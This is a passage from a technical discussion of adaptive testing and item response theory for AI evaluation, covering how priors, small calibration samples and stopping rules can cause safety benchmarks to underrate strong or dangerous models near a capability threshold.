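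Takayama and Shimizu point out that running a model many times reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add a new test-taker. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 models, each run up to 32 times on each item, were enough for stable difficulty estimates when the models differed widely in ability.

Repeated runs help with very hard items. If a model has a 5% chance of passing an item on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of passing at least once in 32 independent attempts, and a single pass lets the tester estimate a finite difficulty. But if all 12 models are far below the item's difficulty, their results cover only the bottom of the item's response curve. The tester has to extrapolate the rest, which matters most for a stronger model.

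Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested these problems most broadly. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three response curves, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The older methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the methods that scaled sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

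The abilities of AI models may well not follow a normal distribution. Jiang and colleagues mention skewed, clustered and multi-peaked distributions, and a calibration group with many small open models and a few frontier models could easily have such a shape. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their curves by variational inference, one of the four methods in the comparison, so the warning is relevant to their item banks, though it does not show that those banks are wrong.

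Land and Bikel used real answers to measure how the number of models affects the detection of wrong answer keys. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 items that their method ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys, as judged by GPT-5.4. With fewer models, spread across the same range of ability, the figure was 97% for 57 models, 90% for 29 and 71% for seven. Finding wrong keys and estimating difficulty are different tasks, but both depend on the shape of an item's curve.

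### Items with overestimated discrimination

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from a small sample. If every calibration model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. With few models, an ordinary item can produce this pattern by chance.

An adaptive test makes this error worse because it selects items with high estimated discrimination. Some of these items do discriminate very well, but others have high estimates only by chance in the calibration sample. The selected items will therefore tend to discriminate less well than estimated.

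The split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the items that looked best kept 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors on the item parameters and 68% with them. On HarmBench, a similar test, the figures were 38% and 76%.

The items lose an even larger share of their information than of their discrimination, because Fisher information grows with the square of discrimination. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, its peak information is about 8% of what the tester expected. At 68%, it is about 46%. The item priors greatly reduce the problem, but on AdvBench the best-looking items still have only about half of their expected information.

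Olea and colleagues simulated adaptive tests built on such estimates. They modelled their items on an English grammar test, calibrated banks of 197 and 788 items on simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 people, and compared adaptive tests with tests of randomly chosen items. When they calibrated the larger bank on 500 people, at some middle levels of ability more than 90% of the items in a 20-item adaptive test had discrimination estimates that were too high.

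As a result, the test seemed more precise than it was. With 500 people in the calibration sample, it overstated the Fisher information by about 30% between abilities −1 and 2, and by almost 40% in some conditions at ability 1. With 1,000 people, the overstatement was 12% to 24%. It was much smaller in tests made of random items. Olea and colleagues expect it to be larger with fewer than 500 test-takers, and every AI calibration sample mentioned here has fewer than that.

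The ability scores were nearly unbiased, so this fault makes a strong model look weak only indirectly, when a test stops at a set precision. Suppose the test uses a standard normal prior on ability and stops when the posterior standard deviation reaches 0.3. The answers must then provide a Fisher information of about 10.1. If the tester overstates the information by 40%, the test stops when the true figure is 7.2, and the model has given fewer answers that could correct a wrong prior.

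Olea and colleagues found that the overstatement was small at extreme abilities. For a model far more able than the calibration group, a lack of hard items is therefore likely to matter more than overestimated discrimination.

Choosing items by difficulty alone almost removed the overstatement but made the ability scores less accurate. Choosing them nearly at random at first, and giving information more weight as the test went on, reduced the overstatement without making the scores less accurate.

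### When the difficulties and the prior are both wrong

A wrong prior on ability and a badly calibrated item bank can produce the same low score. A longer test corrects only the error from the prior, because the tester uses the bank's recorded item difficulties to interpret every answer.

Suppose the bank contains ten items like the one that no calibration model passed, each with a true difficulty of 5, a recorded difficulty of 2.7 and a discrimination of 1. A new model of ability 4 has a 27% chance of passing each one, so it passes 2.7 of the ten on average. The tester expects a model of ability 4 to pass 79% of them, and so treats the failures as evidence of a much lower ability. The table shows the score for the average number of passes.

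| Prior on ability | Score with the true difficulty (5) | Score with the recorded difficulty (2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

With the default prior and the wrong difficulties, the model scores 1.1, lower than with either error alone. Centring the prior on the model's true ability raises the score only to 2.4. If the tester then adds more items with the same fault, the score falls towards 1.7, and the smaller standard error makes the result look more reliable.

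The error in a full adaptive test would probably be smaller than these numbers suggest. After several fails, the test would return to easier items, and if their difficulty ratings are correct, the model would pass most of them and its score would rise. The test would then move back and forth between easy items that the model passes and hard items that it fails more often than the curves predict. A tester might notice this pattern in the answers.

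Dropping the items that no weaker model passed avoids false difficulty estimates but gives the prior more influence, because the remaining items provide little information about a strong model. In the bank of 100 items with discrimination 2, a model of ability 4 scored only 3.0 under the default prior, even though it passed every item. If the bank had also contained ten items of difficulty 4 with correct parameters, the model would have passed about half of them and scored about 3.7.

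## What adaptive tests of AI models have shown

Researchers have run adaptive tests on thousands of AI models, and the tests usually come close to the full-benchmark result with a small fraction of the items. But most of these trials drew their test models at random from the same pool as the calibration models, so a default prior fitted those test models better than it would fit a new frontier model. Errors were larger in trials on newer or stronger models, though none of these trials shows how much of the increase came from the prior.

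The trials have a similar design. Researchers collect many models' answers to a whole benchmark, set some of the models aside, and estimate the item parameters from the other models' answers. They then give each model they set aside a short test, usually by looking up answers it has already given, and compare the result with that model's result on the whole benchmark.

### Capability benchmarks

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two adaptive methods for capability benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues introduced the first, Fluid Benchmarking, in 2025 to track language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Fluid Benchmarking uses item parameters from 102 language models and gives every model the same number of items.

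The second method, Li and colleagues' own ATLAS, tests finished models. They calibrated it on public leaderboard answers from roughly 3,500 to 4,700 models for each of five benchmarks, far more models than any safety study has had. They fitted the three-parameter curve, which allows for guessing.

An ATLAS test starts with an ability estimate of 0 and first gives the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. After each answer, it updates the posterior mean and picks the next item at random from the five with the most Fisher information. The test stops when the standard error reaches a chosen threshold, but it always gives at least 30 items and never more than 500.

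The table compares ATLAS at its strictest threshold, a standard error of 0.1, with 100 randomly chosen items. The errors are average distances from the ability estimates based on the whole item bank.

| Benchmark | Error with 100 random items | Error with ATLAS | Average number of ATLAS items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 0.167 | 0.155 | 70 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.103 | 0.064 | 48 |
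| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenarios) | 0.240 | 0.157 | 41 |

ATLAS limits the prior's influence in two ways. It requires at least 30 items per test, and it calculates the standard error only from the information in the answers, so a narrow prior can't help a test reach the required precision. When the standard error reaches 0.3, the answers have a Fisher information of about 11, and a standard normal prior would pull the ability estimate toward its mean by about 8% of the gap between that mean and the model's true ability. At a standard error of 0.1, the pull would be about 1% of the gap.

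However, the results in the table provide little evidence about the effects of a misplaced prior, because Li and colleagues chose the tenth of the models they used for testing so that their spread of ability resembled that of the calibration models.

### A medical test calibrated on students

The medical study of 38 language models, *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, comes closer to a test with a wrong prior, because it scored the models with a standard normal prior that describes medical students. Its item bank holds 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam. The item parameters and the ability scale come from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students in their fourth or fifth year.

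The AI models were stronger than the students. Their abilities, estimated from the full question bank, ranged from −0.79 to 2.25 and averaged about 1.0, so the prior was centred about one standard deviation too low for the group.

Each adaptive test began with a random item, then chose items by Fisher information and stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The tests used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank. Their scores correlated at 0.988 with the full-bank abilities and were on average only 0.033 too low.

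The researchers also scored each model on randomly chosen items, using the same number of items as in its adaptive test, and averaged the results of 100 such tests. These scores were 0.130 too low on average, and the strongest models were underestimated the most. OpenAI's o1, which had the highest ability on the full bank, ranked third.

This is the clearest measurement of shrinkage on AI models among the studies discussed here, because averaging 100 tests removes most of the chance variation. The size of the error also fits the shrinkage formula, which predicts an average bias of about −0.14 using each model's actual number of items and assuming items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, close to the bank's averages.

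The adaptive scores fit the formula less well. Under the formula, a test that stops at this standard error should keep about 10% of the gap, making the average score about 0.10 too low, and should underrate the strongest models most. Instead, the eight strongest models all scored 0.08 to 0.26 higher on the adaptive test than on the full bank.

These individual scores may be unreliable. The study reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. But 17 of the 37 neighbouring pairs in that order differ by 0.03 or less in full-bank ability, while the adaptive scores have a typical error of 0.15. If errors of that size were independent, each of those pairs would come out in the wrong order more than 40% of the time.

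Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the models' answers. Minimax-m1 passed 75% of its adaptive items and scored 1.83, while o1-mini passed 88% and scored 1.43. The item difficulties in this bank have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so harder items are unlikely to explain the difference. The averages over all 38 models are therefore better evidence than the individual scores or the perfect ranking.

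The study shows that a prior one standard deviation too low need not do much harm on average when the test is reasonably long. It also shows that well-chosen items reduce the harm, since random items with the same prior gave a bias almost four times as large. But the study tested no model more than 2.25 above the prior mean, and every model took at least 23 items.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues adapted Fluid Benchmarking to safety tests, using the same standard normal ability prior for every model. For each of 70 to 100 random splits, they set ten models aside and calibrated the items on the others.

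The measure of success was the rank correlation between the ten models' short-test scores and their full-benchmark safety scores, with a target of 0.90. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last two columns of the table compare adaptive and random items at the test length shown in the middle column.

| Benchmark | Models | Items in the benchmark | Adaptive items needed to reach 0.90 | Rank correlation, adaptive items | Rank correlation, random items |
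|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adaptive item selection helped greatly on three benchmarks and not at all on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven areas of safety, it did better than random selection in very short tests but worse in long ones. Random selection reached the target with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000. Even on AIR-Bench, random selection did almost as well as adaptive selection by about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that this benchmark has few items with high discrimination, so the adaptive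 test soon runs out of them.

WMDP (Bio) is the most relevant of the six benchmarks to dangerous capabilities, because it is the only one that tests just hazardous knowledge. The adaptive test needed only 6% of the benchmark's items, but its advantage over randomly chosen items was small. With 78 items, the rank correlation was 0.90 for the adaptive test and 0.86 for random items. With 234 items, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.91.

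Spagliardi and colleagues expected choosing items adaptively to help most where items vary most in discrimination, which was on WMDP (Bio). The gain there was small. One possible reason is that they estimated discrimination from only 19 models, so some of the variation may be chance.

Another of their comparisons supports this explanation. They scored random items in two ways, by the plain share of safe answers and by the ability estimate. At 78 items, the plain share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the full result, and the ability estimate had 0.80. If all ten models answered the same random items, the prior cannot have caused this difference, and the cause would be how the ability estimate weights the items. Under the two-parameter curve, models that answer the same items under the same prior are ranked by their passes, with each pass weighted by the item's discrimination, whatever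 the prior is.

### When a correct answer counts as unsafe

A correct answer counts as unsafe in the WMDP (Bio) analysis, so the model with the most hazardous knowledge has the lowest θ. Shrinkage raises that score towards 0, which makes the model look safer than it is.

If the most knowledgeable model has a true θ of −3 on this scale, a standard normal prior gives it an average score of −2.14 after ten well-matched items of discrimination 1. If the tester instead counted correct answers as passes, the same model would have a true θ of 3 and an average score of 2.14. Both scores understate the danger because they are closer to zero than the true values.

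On a safety scale, shrinkage makes dangerous models look safer than they are. For the safest models it errs on the side of caution, making them look a little less safe than they are.

The reversed scale also changes the effect of guessing. A model that knows no biology still gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck, and each lucky guess counts as an unsafe answer. The two-parameter curve treats an unsafe answer from a very safe model as nearly impossible, so a lucky guess on a question that few models can answer sharply lowers the model's safety score. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the less serious mistake in a screening test. It also adds noise to the rankings.

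With 78 items, the prior has much less influence than with ten. If the items have discrimination 1 and carry half the maximum information on average, their total Fisher information is about 10, and the prior pulls the estimate about 9% of the way from the true θ to the prior mean. A model with a true θ of −3 would then score about −2.7. The actual figure depends on the items' discriminations and on how many items suit a model this knowledgeable.

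### Ten items on eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models, up to 192, with sizes from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Their eight benchmarks cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, telling the truth and handling risky requests in context. None measures dangerous knowledge or skill, so the results are more relevant to adaptive testing in general than to dangerous capabilities.

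They made 20 random splits of the models, each with 75% for calibration and 25% for testing. They too used a standard normal prior. Their main measure was the error in predicting a model's full-benchmark score. This is more demanding than rank correlation because a test can rank the models correctly and still get their scores wrong.

On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, adaptive tests of about ten items had 18% to 34% less error than tests of ten random items. Their rank correlations with the full results were 0.92 to 0.94, and they used 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks.

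The advantage shrank as the tests got longer. With 25 items, adaptive selection had 4% to 21% lower error on these benchmarks than random selection. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. On a combined score for all eight, the advantage lasted into longer tests, and random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

These results suggest that choosing questions adaptively is most useful in very short tests, where the prior also has the most influence. If a tester can ask 50 questions, a random sample may do as well as an adaptive selection, and it needs neither a prior nor item parameters.

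On HarmBench, choosing items adaptively gave no advantage when Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models, but it reduced the score error for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The two safety studies used different sets of models, numbers of items and measures of success, so their results don't contradict each other. But a tester can't assume that an advantage found with one group of models will hold for another on the same benchmark.

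Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a regression on the calibration models to convert the short-test ability estimate into a predicted full-benchmark score, rather than using the estimate directly as the final result. This step can undo much of the shrinkage. If models of ability 2 usually get a short-test estimate of about 1.43, the regression matches an estimate of 1.43 to the full-benchmark score those models get.

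The correction becomes less reliable the more the new model differs from the calibration models. If the new model scores higher than any of them did, the tester has to extrapolate the regression. The regression also works like a second prior. Some calibration models got very high short-test scores partly by luck, so the regression predicts a slightly lower full score for every model with such a result. This adjustment is right on average for new models from the same pool, but too large for a stronger group, because fewer of that group's high scores come from luck.

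### What a random split can miss

Both safety studies drew their test models at random from the same pool as their calibration models. The main ATLAS experiment did the same, except that it balanced the two groups by ability. The medical study took its parameters from students but did not try different priors.

Randomly splitting models into a calibration set and a held-out set tests whether the method works for another model of the same kind. It does little to reveal a wrong prior, because the two sets have the same average ability, apart from chance. When abilities follow a standard normal distribution, a typical model is about 0.8 from the prior mean. A prior that pulls estimates 9% of the way toward its mean then causes an error of about 0.07 for that model, which is easy to miss among the random errors of a short test. The error for a new model of ability 3 would be about four times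 as large.

The split also rarely leaves the calibration group without strong models. Spagliardi and colleagues had WMDP (Bio) results for 29 models and put ten in the test group in each split. The test group included the most knowledgeable model in about 34% of splits and all of the top three in about 3%. With a quarter of the models in the test group, as in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, it would include all of the top three in fewer than 2% of splits. But when testers evaluate a new frontier model, the calibration group may always lack comparably strong models.

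Rank correlation hides errors too. Suppose a short test puts ten models in the right order, except that the most dangerous one comes fourth instead of first. The rank correlation is still 0.93, above the target of 0.90. If the most dangerous model does come first, its score can still be far too low without changing the rank correlation.

The Anthropic Red Team results show that rank correlation depends little on the prior. On the full benchmark, 67 of the 77 models had estimated abilities of 1.19 or more. A standard normal prior puts the probability of such abilities at 12%, so it fit these models badly. The adaptive test still reached a rank correlation of 0.91 using 51 items, because applying the same prior to every model mostly preserves their order.

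Average error on the ability scale is a better measure, but it can also hide a large error on a single model. Li and colleagues tested 417 models on ARC, a benchmark of science questions. If the test had underrated one of them by a full point, the average error would have risen by only about 0.002.

### Newer models in an adaptive test

Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS on newer models. They estimated the parameters of the ARC items from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then gave the adaptive test to 322 models released later. The table shows the average error in the ability estimates.

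| Standard error at which the test stops | Random split | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.162 |

The errors were 31% to 50% larger for the later models. They were still small compared with the spread of ability, so item parameters from older models remained useful. But these figures are averages of the size of the errors, so they don't show whether the test rated later models too low or too high. Also, many later models on a public leaderboard are small models rather than frontier systems.

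The prior probably explains only part of the increase in error at the strictest setting. If a test reaches a standard error of 0.1, a standard normal prior pulls a score about 1% of the way toward the prior's mean. Even if the later models had been 2 points stronger on average, the prior would have lowered their scores by only about 0.02, while the error rose by 0.042. Changes in how newer models respond to the items are a more likely cause. At a standard error of 0.3, the prior can pull a score up to 8% of the way toward its mean and could account for more of the increase.

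The comparison may also understate the error. Li and colleagues calculated the later models' full-bank abilities using item parameters from the older models. If those parameters are wrong for newer models, the short test and the full bank could both give wrong ability estimates that still agree.

In a further test, they left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which have a different internal design from most of the others, and calibrated on the rest. Compared with a random split, the error rose only from 0.084 to 0.091 at the strictest setting and fell slightly at the other two. An unfamiliar design raised the error less here than a later release date did. However, the test covered only one family, and the researchers did not choose it for being stronger than the calibration models.

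### Models stronger than any seen before

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways to predict a model's accuracy on a full benchmark from its answers to a few items, and deliberately chose stronger models to test the predictions on. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models, and repeated every experiment 100 times.

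In the first experiment, a random 75% of the models were source models, whose complete results the methods could use. The methods predicted the accuracy of the other 25%, the test models. In the second experiment, the source models were the weakest half and the test models were the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Random split, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
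|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The plain average uses no data from the source models, so it worked about equally well in both experiments. The regression is fitted to the source models to predict accuracy on the whole benchmark from answers to the selected items. It was one of the best methods on a random split but one of the worst on stronger models.

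P-IRT and GP-IRT use item response theory. P-IRT selects a fixed set of items by clustering and uses fitted response curves to predict the answers to the rest. GP-IRT combines that prediction with a weighted average of the selected items. Both clearly beat the plain average on a random split but did slightly worse than it on stronger models. The only method that still beat the plain average on stronger models was a weighted estimator that Zhang and colleagues propose.

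A wrong prior on ability matters less as a test gets longer. But the regression's error on stronger models fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points when the number of items rose from 50 to 200, so the main problem must have been the relationship the regression had learned from weaker models. The errors of the two item-response methods fell considerably but stayed above that of the plain average, which would fit a fading prior, wrong item curves or both.

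Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each test model's pattern of right and wrong answers matched those of the source models. For almost every method except the plain average, the error tended to be larger when the test model was less similar to the source models. High ability may therefore be only part of what makes a model hard to predict. A strong model that fails different items from its predecessors is harder to predict than one that fails fewer of the same items.

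This experiment is the strongest warning against relying on random splits, because the same methods did well on one split and poorly on the other. It does not directly measure the danger of an adaptive test, because none of the 11 methods chooses each item based on previous answers and the experiment did not vary a prior on ability. It also reports the size of the errors but not how often the predictions were too low.

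### Predicting new releases from old scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) studied newer models using whole-benchmark scores instead of individual items. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores from an overall level for each model, an average level for each benchmark and two other factors that describe how models differ.

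Researchers treated each of 27 models as if it were a new release. They revealed a few of the model's scores, then predicted the others using those scores and data from only earlier models. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

A few results from the new model greatly improved the predictions, but part of the fall in median error occurs because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 known scores and the researchers reveal ten, the median of all 30 errors lies between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 real prediction errors, so it understates the typical prediction error. With one revealed score, this effect is negligible.

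In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models using either the oldest third or the middle third, given three known scores for each new model. Predictions from the middle third were more accurate. This supports using recent models to set expectations for a new one, although the experiment tested the whole set of data behind a prediction, not a prior on a single ability.

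The 27 models also exclude the hardest cases, such as an unreleased model with an unusually strong dangerous skill, which might have no public scores and no similar predecessor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose models released in the middle of their timeline, up to GPT-5.1, and required each to have more than 20 known scores.

### An experiment that would isolate the prior

None of these studies changes only the prior on ability. The safety studies use adaptive tests but random splits. Zhang and colleagues, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos, test extrapolation but don't choose items adaptively. ATLAS tests newer models adaptively but uses a single prior.

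Researchers could use answers they already have to separate errors caused by the prior from those caused by the item bank or the response curve. They could calibrate an item bank on the weaker half of a group of models and give adaptive tests to the strongest ones, first with a standard normal prior and then with a prior centred on the stronger group's average ability. A fair reference would need item parameters from a calibration that includes strong models. The difference between the two sets of scores would show the effect of the prior, and any error that remained under the better prior would suggest a problem with the item bank or the response curve.

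Repeating both tests with randomly chosen items would show whether adaptive choice makes a wrong prior more or less harmful. The medical study suggests that adaptive choice reduces the harm, because well-chosen items carry more information. That result might not hold if the bank has few hard items for the test to choose from. The researchers would also need to report the signed error for each of the strongest models, because an average over the whole group could hide one model that the test badly underrates.

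## From a low estimate to a missed threshold

A low score does harm when an evaluator acts on it. A wrong prior can lead the evaluator to stop testing too soon and conclude that a dangerous model is below a capability threshold.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule gives every model the same number of items. A wrong prior can't shorten such a test, so the tester knows in advance roughly how much evidence the test will provide to weigh against the prior. But a model far from the prior mean gets no extra items, although it needs them most.

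Variable-length tests usually stop when the standard error falls to a target, often with limits on the number of items. For example, the PROMIS health questionnaires give patients between four and twelve questions and can stop once the standard error is below 0.32, according to *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing*.

A standard error taken from the posterior includes the prior's precision, so a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 meets a standard-error target of 0.5 before the model has answered any items. The table shows results for a model of ability 2.5, with a prior centred on 0 and well-matched items that all have discrimination 1.

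| Prior standard deviation | Items needed to reach a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A tester with the narrowest prior would probably ask at least one question before checking the rule. If the model passes an item of difficulty 0, its score rises to 0.12 and the test ends.

*Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) compared four stopping rules and four scoring methods on 4,000 simulated item banks. Under the standard-error rule, tests scored by the posterior mean with a standard normal prior tended to end too early. In banks of 100 items with difficulties concentrated near the middle, the same rule made tests too long for test-takers of extreme ability, who could not reach the target standard error and had to take the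 longest test allowed. This second problem disappeared in banks of 500 items.

Another rule stops the test when no unused item would provide a minimum amount of information at the current estimate. A prior that is too low doesn't usually end such a test early, because most banks have plenty of items for weaker models. The rule is more sensitive to a prior that is too high. Suppose the hardest item has difficulty 2 and discrimination 2, and the prior is centred on 5. That item has a Fisher information of only 0.01 at the starting estimate, so the test ends before the model answers any items, and the tester reports a score of 5.

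A tester can also stop when the estimate barely changes from one answer to the next. A narrow prior makes every change small, so the estimate can look settled when the model has hardly been tested. If the model passes a first item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the estimate rises by 0.40 under a prior with standard deviation 1, by 0.12 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and by just under 0.02 if it is 0.2. Combs, English and colleagues (2019) used a cutoff of 0.02 in a simulation of stopping rules, which would end the test with the narrowest prior after one answer. In their comparison, the minimum-information rule gave longer tests and more biased estimates than the other rules.

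The PROMIS study tested a related rule, which stops the test when another answer reduces the standard error by less than a set amount. The rule cut the average anxiety test from about ten questions to 5.6 and changed the average score very little. But the study compared these scores with scores from the longer test, not with known true levels, so it could not reveal an error that both tests shared. Under a prior with standard deviation 0.5, the first pass lowers the standard error only from 0.50 to 0.485, so a tester who required a reduction of 0.02 would stop there.

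In a pass-or-fail test, the tester can stop once the score is far enough from the pass mark. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* gives the example of stopping when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, for 95% confidence. If the threshold is 2 and the prior is standard normal, the threshold starts two standard deviations above the estimate. A tester who used the posterior standard deviation as the standard error could then declare the model safe without asking it any questions. The article's rule uses a standard error calculated from the answers alone, which prevents this.

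### Scores that look more precise than they are

A variable-length test can also stop early because the score is wrong. *A Consideration for Variable Length Adaptive Tests* replicated a study by Stocking, which found that a person's true score and the number of items they took predicted, with some accuracy, whether the test had overestimated or underestimated their ability. The replication found the same pattern with a Bayesian stopping rule based on the posterior standard deviation.

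Suppose a model of ability 2.5 answers ten items of difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, and the tester uses a standard normal prior. In 62% of sessions the model passes all ten, which gives a score of 2.08 and a standard error of 0.46. If it fails two, its score is 1.49 and its standard error is 0.33. The items measure abilities near 1 best, so the lower score makes them appear more informative than they are for this model. With a target standard error of 0.35, the test stops if the model fails two items but continues if it passes all ten.

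Dependence between items makes the posterior too narrow as well. The usual calculation assumes that once ability is known, the answer to one item says nothing about the answer to another. Agent tasks can violate this assumption if, for example, several of them need the same software tool and the model cannot operate it. Let ρ be the average correlation between the parts of the answers that ability does not explain. If the n items are equally informative, their effective information is approximately

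I / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Forty well-matched items of discrimination 1 have a total information of 10. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the effective information is only about 2, the same as from eight independent items. A tester who ignores the dependence still reports a posterior standard deviation of 0.30. At this correlation, no number of such items can provide more information than ten independent ones.

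Dependence also makes asking more questions a less effective way to correct a wrong prior. If the tester ignores the dependence, the score moves away from the prior as quickly as before, but it varies much more from one set of items to another. If the tester allows for it, the prior keeps more of its influence on the score.

### A model just above the threshold

Suppose the capability threshold is 2, the model's true ability is 2.5, and it answers ten well-matched items of discrimination 1. Under a standard normal prior, the expected score is about 1.79, and the posterior probability that the model is above the threshold is about 34%. The next table gives the same figures for other priors centred on 0 and for a test of 40 items.

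| Prior standard deviation | Items | Expected score | Posterior standard deviation | Stated chance of being above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.79 | 0.53 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 40 | 2.44 | 0.31 | 92% |
| 1 | 40 | 2.27 | 0.30 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 1.79 | 0.27 | 21% |

These figures use a normal approximation to the posterior and describe a session with an average result. For a model that passes five of ten items of difficulty 2.5, an exact calculation gives 32% instead of 34% for the standard normal prior and 0.3% instead of 0.4% for the narrow one.

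After ten items, the standard normal prior puts the chance that the model meets the threshold at 34%. This is too low, but few evaluators would take it as proof of safety. Under the narrow prior, the same answers give the evaluator false confidence that the model is safe. The expected score then reaches the threshold only after 64 items, compared with 16 under the standard normal prior.

Some statisticians argue that a Bayesian need not worry about when a study stops. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) quotes this view from a review in *The Lancet* and a blog by the statistician Frank Harrell, in a discussion of clinical trials. Harrell imagines a universe of trials in which the true parameters are drawn from the prior. In that universe, claims with a posterior probability of 34% are true 34% of the time, whatever the stopping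 rule.

A tester can rely on this guarantee only if the prior describes the models being tested. If their abilities are centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 1, the average answers in the ten-item example imply a 75% chance that the model is above the threshold, but a tester who assumed a mean of 0 reports 34%.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose all ten items in the test have difficulty 2.5, and the evaluator flags any model whose estimated ability, the posterior mode, is at least 2. A model of ability 2 passes 3.8 of these items on average. A prior centred on 0 with standard deviation σ₀ raises the number of passes needed for a flag from 3.8 to 3.8 + 2/σ₀².

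With no prior, a model needs four passes to reach the threshold. With a standard normal prior, it needs six. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, it would need 12, but only ten are possible. Even a perfect record then gives a score of 1.72, which is below the threshold, so the test cannot flag any model.

Requiring more passes reduces false alarms but increases misses. The table compares a model of ability 2.5, which the evaluator should flag, with one of ability 1.5, which the evaluator should not.

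| Passes needed | Scoring method that requires this | Chance of missing the model of ability 2.5 | Chance of flagging the model of ability 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Maximum likelihood | 17% | 27% |
| 6 | Posterior mode, prior SD 1 | 62% | 3% |
| 12 | Posterior mode, prior SD 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

If most models under test are well below the threshold, the standard normal prior leads to fewer mistakes overall because it prevents so many false alarms.

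An evaluator who minimises average squared error will report the posterior mean, even though a miss is worse than a false alarm in a safety test. If the posterior is roughly symmetric, comparing that mean with the threshold amounts to flagging a model when its chance of being above the threshold exceeds 50%. This cutoff is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

Suppose instead that a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm. The evaluator then minimises the expected cost by flagging the model whenever

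chance of being above the threshold > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 20, the cutoff is about 5%. Under the standard normal prior, the model of ability 2.5 has a calculated chance of 34% of reaching the threshold, so the evaluator flags it even though its score is below the threshold. Under the narrow prior, the calculated chance is 0.4%, and the evaluator would flag the model only if a miss were about 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

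Weighing the consequences can therefore make up for a moderately wrong prior, but it helps little with a narrow one, because the calculation starts from a probability that is far too low.

False alarms also do harm. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety work, that it uses broader biological safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 than for some of its less capable models. These safeguards also restrict biology research abilities that could be used for good. If Anthropic applied them to a model that did not need them, legitimate researchers would lose some of the model's help without any gain in safety.

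### How developers decide what to test

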